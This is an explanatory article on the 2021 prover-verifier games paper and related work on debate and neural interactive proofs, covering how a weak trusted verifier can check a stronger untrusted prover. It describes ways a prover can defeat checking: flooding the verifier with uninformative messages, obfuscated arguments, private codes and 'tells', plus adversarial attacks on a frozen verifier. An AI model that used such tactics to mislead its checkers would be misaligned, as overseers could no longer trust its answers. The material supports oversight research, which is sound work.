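# "Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" (Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse, 2021)

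## The game between an untrusted prover and a weaker verifier

A prover-verifier game trains two neural networks together so that the weaker one learns to check the stronger one's claims. The stronger network, the prover, sends a message meant to make the weaker one, the verifier, answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier only for correct answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse, August 2021) proposed the game.

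The paper addresses how to use an answer from a system that is better at the task than whoever has to check it. Powerful networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, behave erratically on unfamiliar data and can be very confident in wrong predictions. These failures would matter little if somebody could redo the work and compare, but then nobody would need the powerful system. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of an AI system that writes code to a specification in a way that people cannot follow. A weaker, trusted system, which could not have written the code, has to decide whether it meets the specification. Asking the stronger system for an explanation may not help, since a system that can produce a wrong answer can presumably also produce a persuasive explanation for it. The checker therefore needs a kind of explanation that exists only when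 the answer is right.

### Proofs that a weak checker can trust

Complexity theorists have studied checkable explanations, which they call interactive proofs, since the 1980s. In these proofs, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an honest verifier that has limited computing power.

Sudoku shows why this can work. A solver can prove that a puzzle has a solution by filling in the grid. That may take an hour, but checking the result takes a few minutes. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are still in place. Even a solver who wants to hear "yes" regardless of the truth can't fool the checker, because no grid passes if the puzzle has no solution.

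Two properties make the checker reliable. An instance, in what follows, is one concrete problem together with its correct label.

- **Completeness:** for every instance whose answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** for no instance whose answer is "no" can any prover convince the verifier.

Completeness and soundness are each easy to get without the other. A checker who rejects every grid is perfectly sound but useless. A checker who inspects only the rows will accept every correct solution, but will also accept incorrect grids, since anyone can put nine different digits in each row and ignore the columns. Soundness has to hold against every prover, whereas completeness requires only one helpful prover.

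The game also shares the sudoku's asymmetry. A filled-in grid can prove that a solution exists, but not that there is none. The checker therefore answers "no" unless it is convinced otherwise, and the prover always argues for "yes".

Many proof systems allow a small chance of error. In the version that Hammond and Adam-Day use, the verifier accepts a "yes" instance with probability at least 1 − ε_c when paired with the right prover, and rejects a "no" instance with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever the prover does. The two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, must add up to less than 1. This rules out a verifier that accepts every instance with the same probability q, because its error rates would be 1 − q and q, which add up to exactly 1.

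Anil and colleagues translate the two properties into recall and precision, which can be measured on a set of labelled instances. Recall is the share of all "yes" instances that the verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted instances whose answer is "yes". Suppose 50 of 100 instances are "yes" instances. A verifier that accepts all 50, and 10 of the others by mistake, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 50/60, or about 0.83. A verifier that accepts 30 of the 50 and nothing else has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 1.

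The translated requirements are the "possibility of perfect recall", meaning that some prover must exist with which the verifier reaches a recall of 1, and the "guarantee of perfect precision", meaning that no prover can push the verifier's precision below 1. The guarantee is the main difficulty. A verifier with a precision of 1 against the prover it trained with may still be fooled by a different or stronger one, and no experiment can test every possible prover. The paper's fairly modest hope is to find a protocol (what the prover learns to send and what the verifier learns to accept) that makes the whole system more reliable than the verifier alone, even if it may fall short of mathematical soundness.

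### What each network minimises

An instance enters the game as an input x with a correct label y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover receives x and sends a message z, which in the basic set-up is a list of numbers. The verifier receives both x and z and assigns a probability to each answer. The two networks then adjust their weights to lower two different losses:

L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)]

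L_p = E[−log p_v(y′ | x, z)]

Here p_v(y | x, z) is the probability the verifier assigns to the label y after seeing the input and the message, and E is the average over instances and messages. Both losses depend on the verifier's probabilities, so the prover can lower its loss only by changing those probabilities. The formulas differ only in the label, which is the correct label y in the verifier's loss and y′, the answer the prover defends, in the prover's. Anil and colleagues fix y′ at 1, or "yes", for every instance.

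Some numbers show what this does (with natural logarithms):

| Correct answer | Verifier's probability of "yes" | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| "yes" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "no" | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| "no" | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| "no" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

On a "yes" instance, y and y′ are the same label, so the two losses are equal. A clearer message that raises the verifier's probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.95 helps both players equally. On a "no" instance, the same shift cuts the prover's loss to a tenth and more than triples the verifier's. The verifier benefits there from becoming harder to persuade, which sharply raises the prover's loss. The players' interests therefore align on recall but conflict on precision, and one prover network, with one set of weights, has to handle both kinds of instance.

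In practice, the logarithm also gives the losing player the strongest training signal. With this loss, the signal that reaches the verifier's output for a label is proportional to 1 minus the probability the verifier already gives that label, so it is 0.95 at a probability of 0.05 and 0.05 at a probability of 0.95. A player therefore stops learning only when the verifier gives nearly all its probability to the label that player's loss favors.

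Training the prover to defend "yes" even when it is false keeps the two networks from relying on a private code. If y′ were set equal to y, so that both networks wanted the correct answer, such a code would be the easiest solution. The prover would work out the answer and signal it, say with a positive first number for "yes" and a negative one for "no", and the verifier would learn to read the signal without checking anything. Accuracy during training would be excellent, but any later prover could get a "yes" just by sending a positive number. With y′ fixed at "yes", the code stops working. If a positive number earned a "yes", the prover would send one on every instance, and the number would soon carry no information about the correct answer. Only messages that the verifier can test against x stay useful.

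The verifier must be too weak to solve the problem alone, since otherwise it does not need the prover's messages, but strong enough to check them. Hammond and Adam-Day later included these assumptions in a formal definition, in which the verifier aims at the true label but cannot solve the problem unaided, the prover can solve it, and their objectives do not fully agree. Anil and colleagues handicap the verifier through its architecture, for instance with a smaller or shallower network. They concede that the handicap is awkward to choose on toy problems, but expect this difficulty to disappear on hard ones. One of their examples is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. A list of 40 numbers has more than a trillion possible selections, while checking a proposed selection takes at most 39 additions. Almost any small network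 that can learn to add will therefore be able to check a selection but not solve the problem alone.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Each network's best strategy depends on the other's, so whether training can end in a good protocol is a game-theoretic question. A strategy is a setting of all of a network's weights. The verifier's weights determine which messages it accepts on which inputs.

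In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first. The other player, the follower, sees the commitment and picks its best reply. If w₁ is the leader's weights and w₂*(w₁) is the follower's best reply, the leader minimises its loss L₁(w₁, w₂*(w₁)), so it has to account for how changing w₁ would change the reply.

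A tax office that publishes its rules on receipts before the tax year starts is a Stackelberg leader. If it announced that it would accept handwritten notes, many people would send them, and a competent office anticipates this before it publishes. In the Nash case, the office would choose its rules by treating the receipts people already send as fixed. The prover-verifier game can take either form, and either player can lead in the Stackelberg form. These options, combined with when the players learn the instance, give eight orders of play, not all of which lead to reliable checking.

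### One message and one prover

Anil and colleagues study only the simplest exchange, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides without replying. They note that this puts their game close to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Sudoku (generalised to grids of any size) and subset sum are both in NP. The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because NP contains many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. As a possible way around the restriction, they mention that the message could encode the weights of another network, which would then answer the verifier's questions. This would bring the exchange closer to a real interactive proof, but they did not try it.

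The best-known related game is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

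In theory, a second player with the opposite interest adds a lot of power. Suppose a prover claims to know the exact number of primes below about a million. A single prover could list them all, but the list grows exponentially with the number of digits in the bound. In a debate, the first player gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the second player points to it. The first player then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. With enough turns for this kind of argument and perfect play on both sides, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and also perfect play in turn-limited Go. Hammond and Adam-Day's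 comparison of protocols likewise assigns NP to the game of Anil and colleagues and PSPACE to debate. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

The prover-verifier game differs from debate in the number of provers, but Anil and colleagues put more weight on a difference in aim. They read Irving and colleagues as expecting competition between the debaters to make the method robust, whereas they themselves want to use the game to discover proof protocols. In debate, people fix the rules of argument beforehand, and the standard of judgement comes from a human or a model trained to predict the human's verdicts. In the prover-verifier game, nobody specifies what a convincing message looks like, so the verifier has to learn its standard of proof during training. In one of the paper's toy tasks, the message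 came to encode where in an image the verifier should look.

Even with this freedom, training requires instances with known answers, because the loss L_v contains the correct label. The debate proposal is for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, where such labels are scarce. A prover-verifier game can help with those tasks only if a protocol learned on problems with known answers also works on problems without them.

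Later work on debate gives Anil and colleagues some support on whether rivalry is enough, since it finds that rivalry works only under carefully designed rules. The difficulty is obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument containing a flaw that the honest opponent cannot efficiently find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which classes the prover-verifier game among single-prover interactive proofs, addresses this by restricting what a debater may argue. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims. The other may either contest a sub-claim or win outright by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims. A claim that two thirds of the published papers support a finding survives this test, because if most papers in fact do not support it, at least a quarter of those counted as support must be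 false, and a few random checks will probably expose one. A claim that 50 papers out of 99 support the finding fails, because one bad paper would overturn the majority.

For problems that split up in this stable way, Li and colleagues prove that honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol for the same problems offered only a Stackelberg equilibrium, which they consider much harder to reach in training. The prover-verifier game has no dominant strategies, because the prover's best message depends on what the verifier accepts, and the verifier's best rule for accepting depends on what the prover tends to send. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who commits first.

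## Which order of play leads to reliable checking

For each of the eight orders of play, Anil and colleagues ask whether being an equilibrium is necessary or sufficient for a protocol to be complete and sound. It is *necessary* if every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, so that limiting a search to equilibria excludes none of these protocols. It is *sufficient* if every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol, so that a search that ends in an equilibrium has succeeded.

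| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
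| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Sufficiency matters most to anyone training the networks, and it holds only for the two orders in which the verifier commits before anything else happens.

### When the verifier already knows the instance

In four of the eight orders, the verifier learns the instance before it picks a strategy, so it needs no proof. It can always answer "yes" or always answer "no", and one of these is right for that instance. The verifier picks that one and has zero loss whatever the prover sends, but it learns nothing that would help with the next instance. Anil and colleagues call this the "trivial verifier".

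This argument shows that an equilibrium is not sufficient. The table's "no" under "necessary" is harder to justify for these four orders. A complete and sound protocol also gives the verifier zero loss and leaves the prover nothing to gain, so it seems to be an equilibrium, though not the only one. The failure is easy to avoid in practice, because one set of weights normally has to work for thousands of instances.

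### When the prover commits first

Anil and colleagues prove that prover-first equilibria are neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable checking (their Theorem 1). Their proof uses a game small enough to solve by hand, in which a prover that commits first does best by revealing nothing about the input. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. The prover can report the input truthfully or always send the token 2. The verifier sees only the message. It can answer "yes" only to message 1, always answer "no", always answer "yes", or mix these rules.

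Suppose the prover commits to truthful reports. The verifier's best reply is to accept only message 1, which brings its own loss to zero. The prover's loss is then

½ × (−log 1) + ½ × (−log 0) = 0 + ∞ = ∞

because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero when the input is 0. Now suppose the prover commits to sending 2 every time. The message carries no information, so the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½. The prover's loss is −log ½ = log 2, or about 0.69, on both inputs. (The paper prints this as 1, because it uses base-2 logarithms there.)

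The prover therefore sends 2. The truthful protocol is complete and sound, but it is not an equilibrium. The verifier can only guess under the uninformative protocol, which is an equilibrium.

The result does not depend on the infinite loss in the example. A verifier that replies optimally assigns "yes" its probability given the message. These probabilities average out to the share of "yes" instances, here ½, whatever the prover does. The prover controls only how far they spread around that average, and a logarithmic loss penalises spread. If the verifier assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the prover's average loss is (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it reveals nothing. A prover that minimised the probability of a "no" would be indifferent, since that probability averages ½ in both cases.

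Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can no longer tell what is true. They also show that gradient descent leads to this failure in a similar toy game.

### When both commit at once

In the simultaneous game with the instance revealed last, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 3), meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The verifier already answers every instance correctly, so its loss is zero. The prover already convinces the verifier on every "yes" instance, and soundness means that no message would convince it on a "no" instance.

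A Nash equilibrium need not give reliable checking. In the two-input game, suppose the prover always sends 2 and the verifier gives each answer a probability of ½ whatever message it receives. The prover can't gain by reporting truthfully, because the verifier ignores its messages, and the verifier can't gain by reading them, because they never vary. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it persists because neither player can set up a protocol on its own. Anil and colleagues call this the "coordination problem".

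### When the verifier commits first

A verifier that leads can solve the coordination problem by itself. It announces what it will accept, and the prover has to work with that. Theorem 2 states that verifier-first equilibria are both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol, provided that the players learn the instance after the verifier has committed. The argument for necessity is the same as in the simultaneous game. The argument for sufficiency has four steps:

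1. By assumption, some strategy available to the verifier is complete and sound.
2. If the verifier commits to that strategy, the prover replies with a correct proof of every "yes" instance, since it can achieve nothing on the "no" instances.
3. The verifier's loss is then zero.
4. Any flawed strategy gives the verifier a positive loss, either because no message can prove some "yes" instance or because the prover will exploit a gap on some "no" instance. A verifier that foresees the reply will therefore never choose a flawed strategy.

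It follows that every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Tracking how the prover's best reply shifts takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it is also a verifier-first one.

### The perfect verifier

Step 1 assumes that a deterministic, error-free verifier exists and that the verifier network can represent it. This is reasonable for sudoku, but much less so for checking whether a long program meets its specification, because a small network that never errs on any program seems infeasible. Without the assumption, a flawed verifier has no better strategy to switch to, and step 4 fails.

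A verifier that ignores the prover and solves the problem alone also satisfies the assumption. Theorem 2 therefore does not guarantee that the verifier uses the prover's messages. That guarantee would require a verifier too weak to solve the problem alone, which the theorem does not assume.

Step 2 has a less obvious problem. A perfect verifier gives "yes" a probability of exactly zero on every "no" instance, whatever the message, so the prover's loss there is infinite. If "no" instances ever occur, the prover's average loss is therefore infinite whether it proves the "yes" instances or sends gibberish. In the two-input game, the prover's loss against the verifier that accepts only message 1 is infinite whether the prover reports truthfully or always sends 2.

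Under the paper's definitions, then, all the prover's strategies tie, so how helpful the prover is depends on how it breaks the tie. Anil and colleagues give no rule for breaking it. They assume in a footnote that equilibria are unique, which is not the case here.

The two usual conventions for ties each save only half of the theorem:

- **The prover breaks ties against the verifier.** It sends gibberish, and the perfect verifier rejects every "yes" instance. Committing to perfect checking is then a bad move, so a good protocol need not be an equilibrium.
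- **The prover breaks ties in the verifier's favor.** Some unsound verifiers now pass. Take a verifier that is perfect except that it accepts one bogus message on one "no" instance. Sending that message would not lower the prover's average loss, because the other "no" instances keep it infinite. An obliging prover never sends it, so the verifier's loss is zero and the pair counts as an equilibrium, although a different prover could fool the verifier.

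The problem does not arise when the order of play is verifier, instance, prover. The prover then minimises its loss on each instance separately, so it proves every "yes" instance and exploits every gap in the verifier's checking.

It also matters less for real networks. They produce probabilities with a softmax function, whose output gets close to zero but never reaches it. Suppose the verifier in the two-input game can't go below 0.01 or above 0.99. The prover's average losses are then:

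| Prover's strategy | Prover commits first | Verifier commits first to accepting only message 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Always sends 2 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The prover's loss from truthful reports is the same in both orders, but its loss from saying nothing differs greatly. A verifier that moves second has to guess when it gets no information, which benefits the prover, whereas one that has already committed keeps rejecting. Once the infinite losses are removed, the prover has a definite reason to help, though the theorem then holds only approximately. Anil and colleagues leave the behavior of approximate equilibria to future work.

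### What a verifier gains from tolerating errors

Hammond and Adam-Day restate the result for verifiers with no error (their Proposition 16) and accept it, but they consider its theoretical strength "severely limited". If no prover can ever fool the verifier, even by luck, then a record of one successful conversation is a certificate that anyone can check. The problem is therefore in NP, and a written proof would work as well as a conversation. A deterministic verifier has the same limitation, because a given message either always fools it or never does.

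A colour-blind verifier who tolerates a small chance of error can check a claim that a written certificate could not convince her of. A prover claims that two otherwise identical socks have different colours. The verifier holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of fooling her over ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

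Interactive proofs that allow such errors cover all of PSPACE, but that reach depends on the verifier's questions as much as on the tolerance for errors. In the prover-verifier game the verifier asks no questions, and complexity theorists generally expect that tolerating errors in a one-message proof lets it cover little or nothing beyond NP.

The more damaging objection is that the match between equilibria and valid protocols breaks down once errors are allowed. A protocol is valid in this looser sense if its error rates ε_c and ε_s add up to less than 1. Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 7 states that a verifier-first equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. Their example has four inputs, of which the odd ones are "yes" instances, and a prover with only three strategies:

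| Input | Correct answer | Probability | Message from "parity" | Message from "fold" | Message from "copy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "no" | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | "yes" | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "no" | a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | "yes" | 1 − 3a | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These messages follow the paper's formulas, not its table, which swaps 0 and 1 for "parity" and would break the proof. The verifier mixes three rules. "Middle" accepts messages 1 and 2, "low" accepts 0 and 1, and "open" accepts everything. None is perfect, so Theorem 2 does not apply.

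The "not necessary" half of the proof works. A verifier that uses "middle" with probability 5/8 and "low" with probability 3/8 accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 3 never. Paired with "parity", it accepts both "yes" inputs every time, so ε_c is 0. None of the three prover strategies gets a "no" input accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so ε_s is 5/8 and the protocol is valid. That error rate is high, but requiring acceptance in all of ten independent runs reduces it to under 1%.

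This valid protocol is not an equilibrium, because the prover lowers its loss by switching from "parity" to "fold". With "parity", its loss is a·log(8/3) on each of inputs 0 and 2, or a·log(64/9) in total. With "fold", the loss on input 2 falls to a·log(8/5) and the total to a·log(64/15). The switch is fairly harmless, since the verifier and "fold" still form a valid protocol.

The "not sufficient" half would matter more, but it does not seem to follow from the strategies as printed. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that when input 3 is common enough (a ≤ 2/9), the only equilibrium pairs "copy" with a verifier whose errors add up to 1 or more. Their argument requires every verifier to reject input 3 unless the prover plays "copy". But "fold" sends message 1 on input 3, and all three rules accept message 1, so "copy" is never better for the prover than "fold". The two halves of the proof also contradict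 each other, because the first half relies on the verifier accepting input 3 from "parity".

In the actual equilibrium of the game as printed, the verifier plays "middle" and "low" half the time each. Its errors are 0 and ½, so it is valid. The same argument appears uncorrected in both Hammond and Adam-Day's preprint and the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

The proposition itself is still true, as a simpler game can show. Here the verifier ignores messages altogether and can mix two rules with the constant answers "yes" and "no":

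| Input | Probability | Correct answer | Rule F | Rule G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | "yes" | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | 0.6 | "no" | Rejects | Accepts |
| C | 0.2 | "no" | Accepts | Rejects |

An equal mix of F and G is valid, with errors of 0 and ½. Its average log loss is 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55. The verifier can halve this loss by mixing F equally with a constant "no". It always gets the common input B right and accepts A and C half the time each, for a loss of 0.4 × log 2, or about 0.28. No other mix does better, so this is the equilibrium. But the errors are now ½ and ½, summing to 1. The verifier accepts a "yes" instance and a "no" instance equally often, so repeated runs cannot distinguish them. This happens because the average loss is lower when the verifier gives up accuracy on the rare inputs to do well on the common one.

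### Worst-case losses and several rounds

Hammond and Adam-Day change the losses so that valid protocols and equilibria match again. Their verifier minimises ε_c + ε_s, where ε_c is the error rate on the worst instance whose answer is "yes" and ε_s is the error rate on the worst instance whose answer is "no", however rare those instances are. Their prover minimises ε_c − ε_s, so it still gains from convincing the verifier whether or not the answer is "yes". The two also exchange messages over several rounds, which lets the verifier ask questions. They prove (Theorem 8) that, if a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game.

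In the three-input game, the new loss returns the verifier to the equal mix of F and G, whose errors add up to ½. It also removes the infinite losses. Against a perfect verifier, the prover's loss is ε_c, which it can lower by supplying good proofs.

However, "approximate" is a loose condition here. If the best achievable errors add up to 0.2, the prover may fall short of its best reply by as much as 0.8. Hammond and Adam-Day choose these margins so that the verifier's condition amounts to total errors below 1, and the theorem comes close to restating the definition of a valid protocol.

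Good worst-case performance is also difficult to train for, because a finite sample of instances gives an average loss directly but may miss the worst instance. One remedy Hammond and Adam-Day propose is a third player, an adversary that searches for the "yes" instance and the "no" instance on which the verifier does worst. They prove that adding this player leaves the equilibria between prover and verifier unchanged. But the adversary must be able to produce any instance, and in their ICLR presentation they concede that combining a Stackelberg game with worst-case losses makes these equilibria hard to reach.

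## Whether training finds the protocol: the two toy experiments

The equilibrium theorems identify good outcomes for the two networks, but they don't establish whether training reaches them. Gradient descent changes each network's weights in small steps in the direction that lowers that network's own loss, and it can settle on a different outcome or never settle. Anil and colleagues prove that it finds a good protocol in one very small task. They then run experiments on that task and on a slightly larger one.

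### The binary erasure channel

The small task extends the two-input game from the proof of Theorem 1, in which the correct answer is "yes" if the input bit is 1. The prover can now send either the true bit or one of several spare tokens, but never the false bit, and the verifier still sees only what the prover sends. The spare tokens are called erasures because, in information theory, a channel that either delivers a bit correctly or loses it is a binary erasure channel.

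Because the prover cannot send false bits, the verifier never has to test a claim against the input, as it would in a real proof system. Token 1 can come only from a "yes" instance, so a verifier that accepts only token 1 is complete and sound. The verifier only has to learn which token cannot be faked. The task is therefore useful for studying training dynamics, but not for much else.

If all erasures count as one token, two numbers describe the prover: a is the probability that it sends token 1 when the bit is 1, and b is the probability that it sends token 0 when the bit is 0. Three numbers describe the verifier: q₁, q₀ and q₂ are its probabilities of "yes" after token 1, token 0 and an erasure. The verifier's loss includes label smoothing, which prevents infinite losses by keeping these probabilities away from 0 and 1. Smoothing of strength λ has the same effect as adding λ of a "yes"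 and λ of a "no" to every message the verifier learns from.

Take a = b = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. A verifier that has fully adapted to this prover has q₁ = 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.92 and q₀ = 0.1/1.2 ≈ 0.08. An erasure is equally likely to come from either bit, so q₂ = 0.5. The prover's loss, summed over the two bits, is

L(a, b) = −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂

In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the verifier's probabilities as fixed, and its gradients are

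∂L/∂a = log q₂ − log q₁ ≈ −0.61

∂L/∂b = log q₂ − log q₀ ≈ +1.79

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a rises and b falls. The prover proves more of the "yes" cases and hides more of the "no" cases, so a larger share of erasures comes from "no" cases. By the time a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, q₂ has fallen to 0.18 and the gradient for a has grown to −1.65, which increases the pressure to prove "yes" cases. Once a reaches 1, an erasure reveals a "no" as surely as token 0 does, and b stops changing. According to Theorem 4, training reaches this outcome from any starting point where the prover gives every permitted message some probability, if the learning rates are reasonable.

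A prover that commits first must also count how the verifier will react. This adds a second term to each gradient:

| Part of the prover's gradient | For a | For b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, with the verifier fixed | −0.61 | +1.79 |
| Effect through the verifier's reaction | +0.83 | −0.83 |
| Total when the prover commits first | +0.23 | +0.96 |

Sending token 1 more often removes "yes" cases from the erasures. The verifier then becomes less likely to answer "yes" to an erasure, which raises the prover's loss on every erasure it still sends. Here that increase is larger than the direct reduction in loss. Both totals are positive, so a and b both fall until the prover sends only erasures. Theorem 5 shows that the signs are the same whenever a and b are below 1, so the prover always ends up sending only erasures.

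The prover's average loss per bit is lowest, at 0.69, when it sends only erasures. The loss is 0.99 at the starting point and 1.29 under the protocol that the simultaneous game reaches. In that game, each step the prover takes lowers its loss against the current verifier, but the verifier's adjustments raise the loss by more.

### Which network should learn faster

The proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. The experiment on this task likewise uses five verifier updates for every prover update. Anil and colleagues found that extra verifier updates help especially early in training, when the verifier might otherwise learn to ignore the messages.

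Updating the verifier five times per prover update is a strange choice if the goal is the verifier-first equilibrium, which the paper's stronger theorem supports. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) require the leader to learn more slowly than the follower, because the leader's update assumes that the follower has already reacted. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore recommend updating the prover faster than the verifier, although they acknowledge that their own experiments don't do this. By this rule, the five-to-one ratio makes the prover the leader, which is an order of play that fails.

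Training still works because a slow learning rate is not enough to make a player a leader. A leader must also account for the follower's reaction, the second row of the table, which ordinary gradient descent leaves out. This omission is harmless in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, because once the follower has minimised its own loss, a small change in its reply no longer affects the leader's loss either. But the prover-verifier game is not zero-sum, since the two losses are equal on "yes" instances. For such games, Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, consider plain gradient steps an unreasonable way to find Stackelberg equilibria, which may not even be points where those steps come to rest. Missing the Stackelberg equilibrium helps here because it is the bad one.

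*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the shortcut of dropping the reaction term and relying on a slow leader, and describes it as common practice. In the erasure task, this shortcut reverses the direction in which *a* moves.

The shortcut seems much safer when the verifier leads. On any single instance, both losses depend only on the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover has already found the best message for that instance, small changes to the message don't affect that probability, and therefore don't affect the verifier's loss, so the missing term is zero. This requires a prover that can optimise its message for every instance separately, which a network with one set of weights can only approximate.

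Anil and colleagues search for Nash equilibria, which avoids calculating the follower's reaction, a step that involves second derivatives of the follower's loss with respect to its weights. One of them, Guodong Zhang, had already developed a method with Wang and colleagues that approximates this calculation for leader-follower games, but they did not use it. Their summary table lists the verifier-first orders as converging locally, meaning from nearby starting points, although neither of their two convergence theorems covers that case. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also take the verifier-first game as inspiration for their language-model version, but they optimise losses that converge better in practice.

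The two networks take turns to update, using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The argument for taking turns comes from *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the prover-verifier paper. Suppose, for example, that one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it, so the equilibrium is at (0, 0). From (1, 1), a simultaneous step of size 0.1 leads to (0.9, 1.1), and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows from 2 to 2.02. If the second player instead responds to the new x, the step leads to (0.9, 1.09), and the squared distance falls to 1.998. In this game, simultaneous steps of any size drift away from the equilibrium, whereas alternating steps stay within a bounded distance of it if they are small enough.

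For a better-behaved class of games, Zhang and colleagues prove that alternating updates also converge much faster near the equilibrium. The number of steps grows with the square of the condition number, a measure of how badly scaled the problem is, for simultaneous updates, but only linearly for alternating ones. These proofs make alternation a sensible default for the prover-verifier game, but they don't guarantee that it works there because they cover only zero-sum games.

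### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading because the prover's messages may contain a "tell", an irrelevant feature that happens to differ between "yes" and "no" instances. A verifier that relies on a tell has the same weakness as one that relies on a private code.

Anil and colleagues therefore freeze the verifier after training and attack it in two ways. First, they train the prover for another 500 gradient steps, which they found was enough for it to nearly converge. Second, they drop the prover network and adjust the message for each instance directly to maximise the verifier's score for "yes". They start from the prover's own message and optimise it with L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the score curves and can therefore take better steps than plain gradient descent. Each of these attacks could run for up to 300 steps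 but almost always stopped earlier, when further steps made hardly any difference.

The attacks test whether the protocol is a verifier-first equilibrium, because they correspond to the two orders of play in which the verifier commits first. Retraining the prover corresponds to the order in which the instance comes last, since the prover must use one set of weights for all instances. Optimising a message directly corresponds to the order in which the prover moves last, since the message can be fitted to a particular instance.

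L-BFGS finds only a nearby local maximum, so the second attack may be weaker than it looks. The prover's message may already be close to such a maximum, since training has pushed it towards whatever the verifier accepts. Restarting from many random messages would have been a harder test, but the paper mentions no restarts. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find.

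### Finding a plus sign

The second task, FindThePlus, does involve looking at an input. Each input is an image of 10 × 10 red or blue pixels, containing exactly one plus sign that fits in a 3 × 3 square. The answer depends on the colour of the plus, but the paper is inconsistent about which colour means "yes". The task description assigns "yes" to red, while in the figures and the discussion of the results, the prover argues for a blue plus. The results should be the same either way, because swapping the colours leaves the task unchanged. Blue means "yes" from here on.

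The prover is a small convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, that takes the whole image as input and sends the verifier a message of 32 numbers. The verifier has four "heads", each of which turns the message into a horizontal and a vertical shift and then views the image at that position, magnified by a factor of two. A linear classifier produces the answer from a weighted sum of the pixels in the four views. The verifier can learn to ignore the message when setting the shifts.

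Anil and colleagues pretrained the prover to classify the images itself, so that its first messages would be related to the answer and therefore useful to the verifier. This made training considerably faster on FindThePlus but had no effect on the erasure task. They stopped pretraining after 100 steps, when the prover was right about 80% of the time, because pretraining it to convergence made the results worse. They connect this with neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained classifier to represent all members of a class in nearly the same way. The prover's representation could then lose the location of the plus, which the verifier needs.

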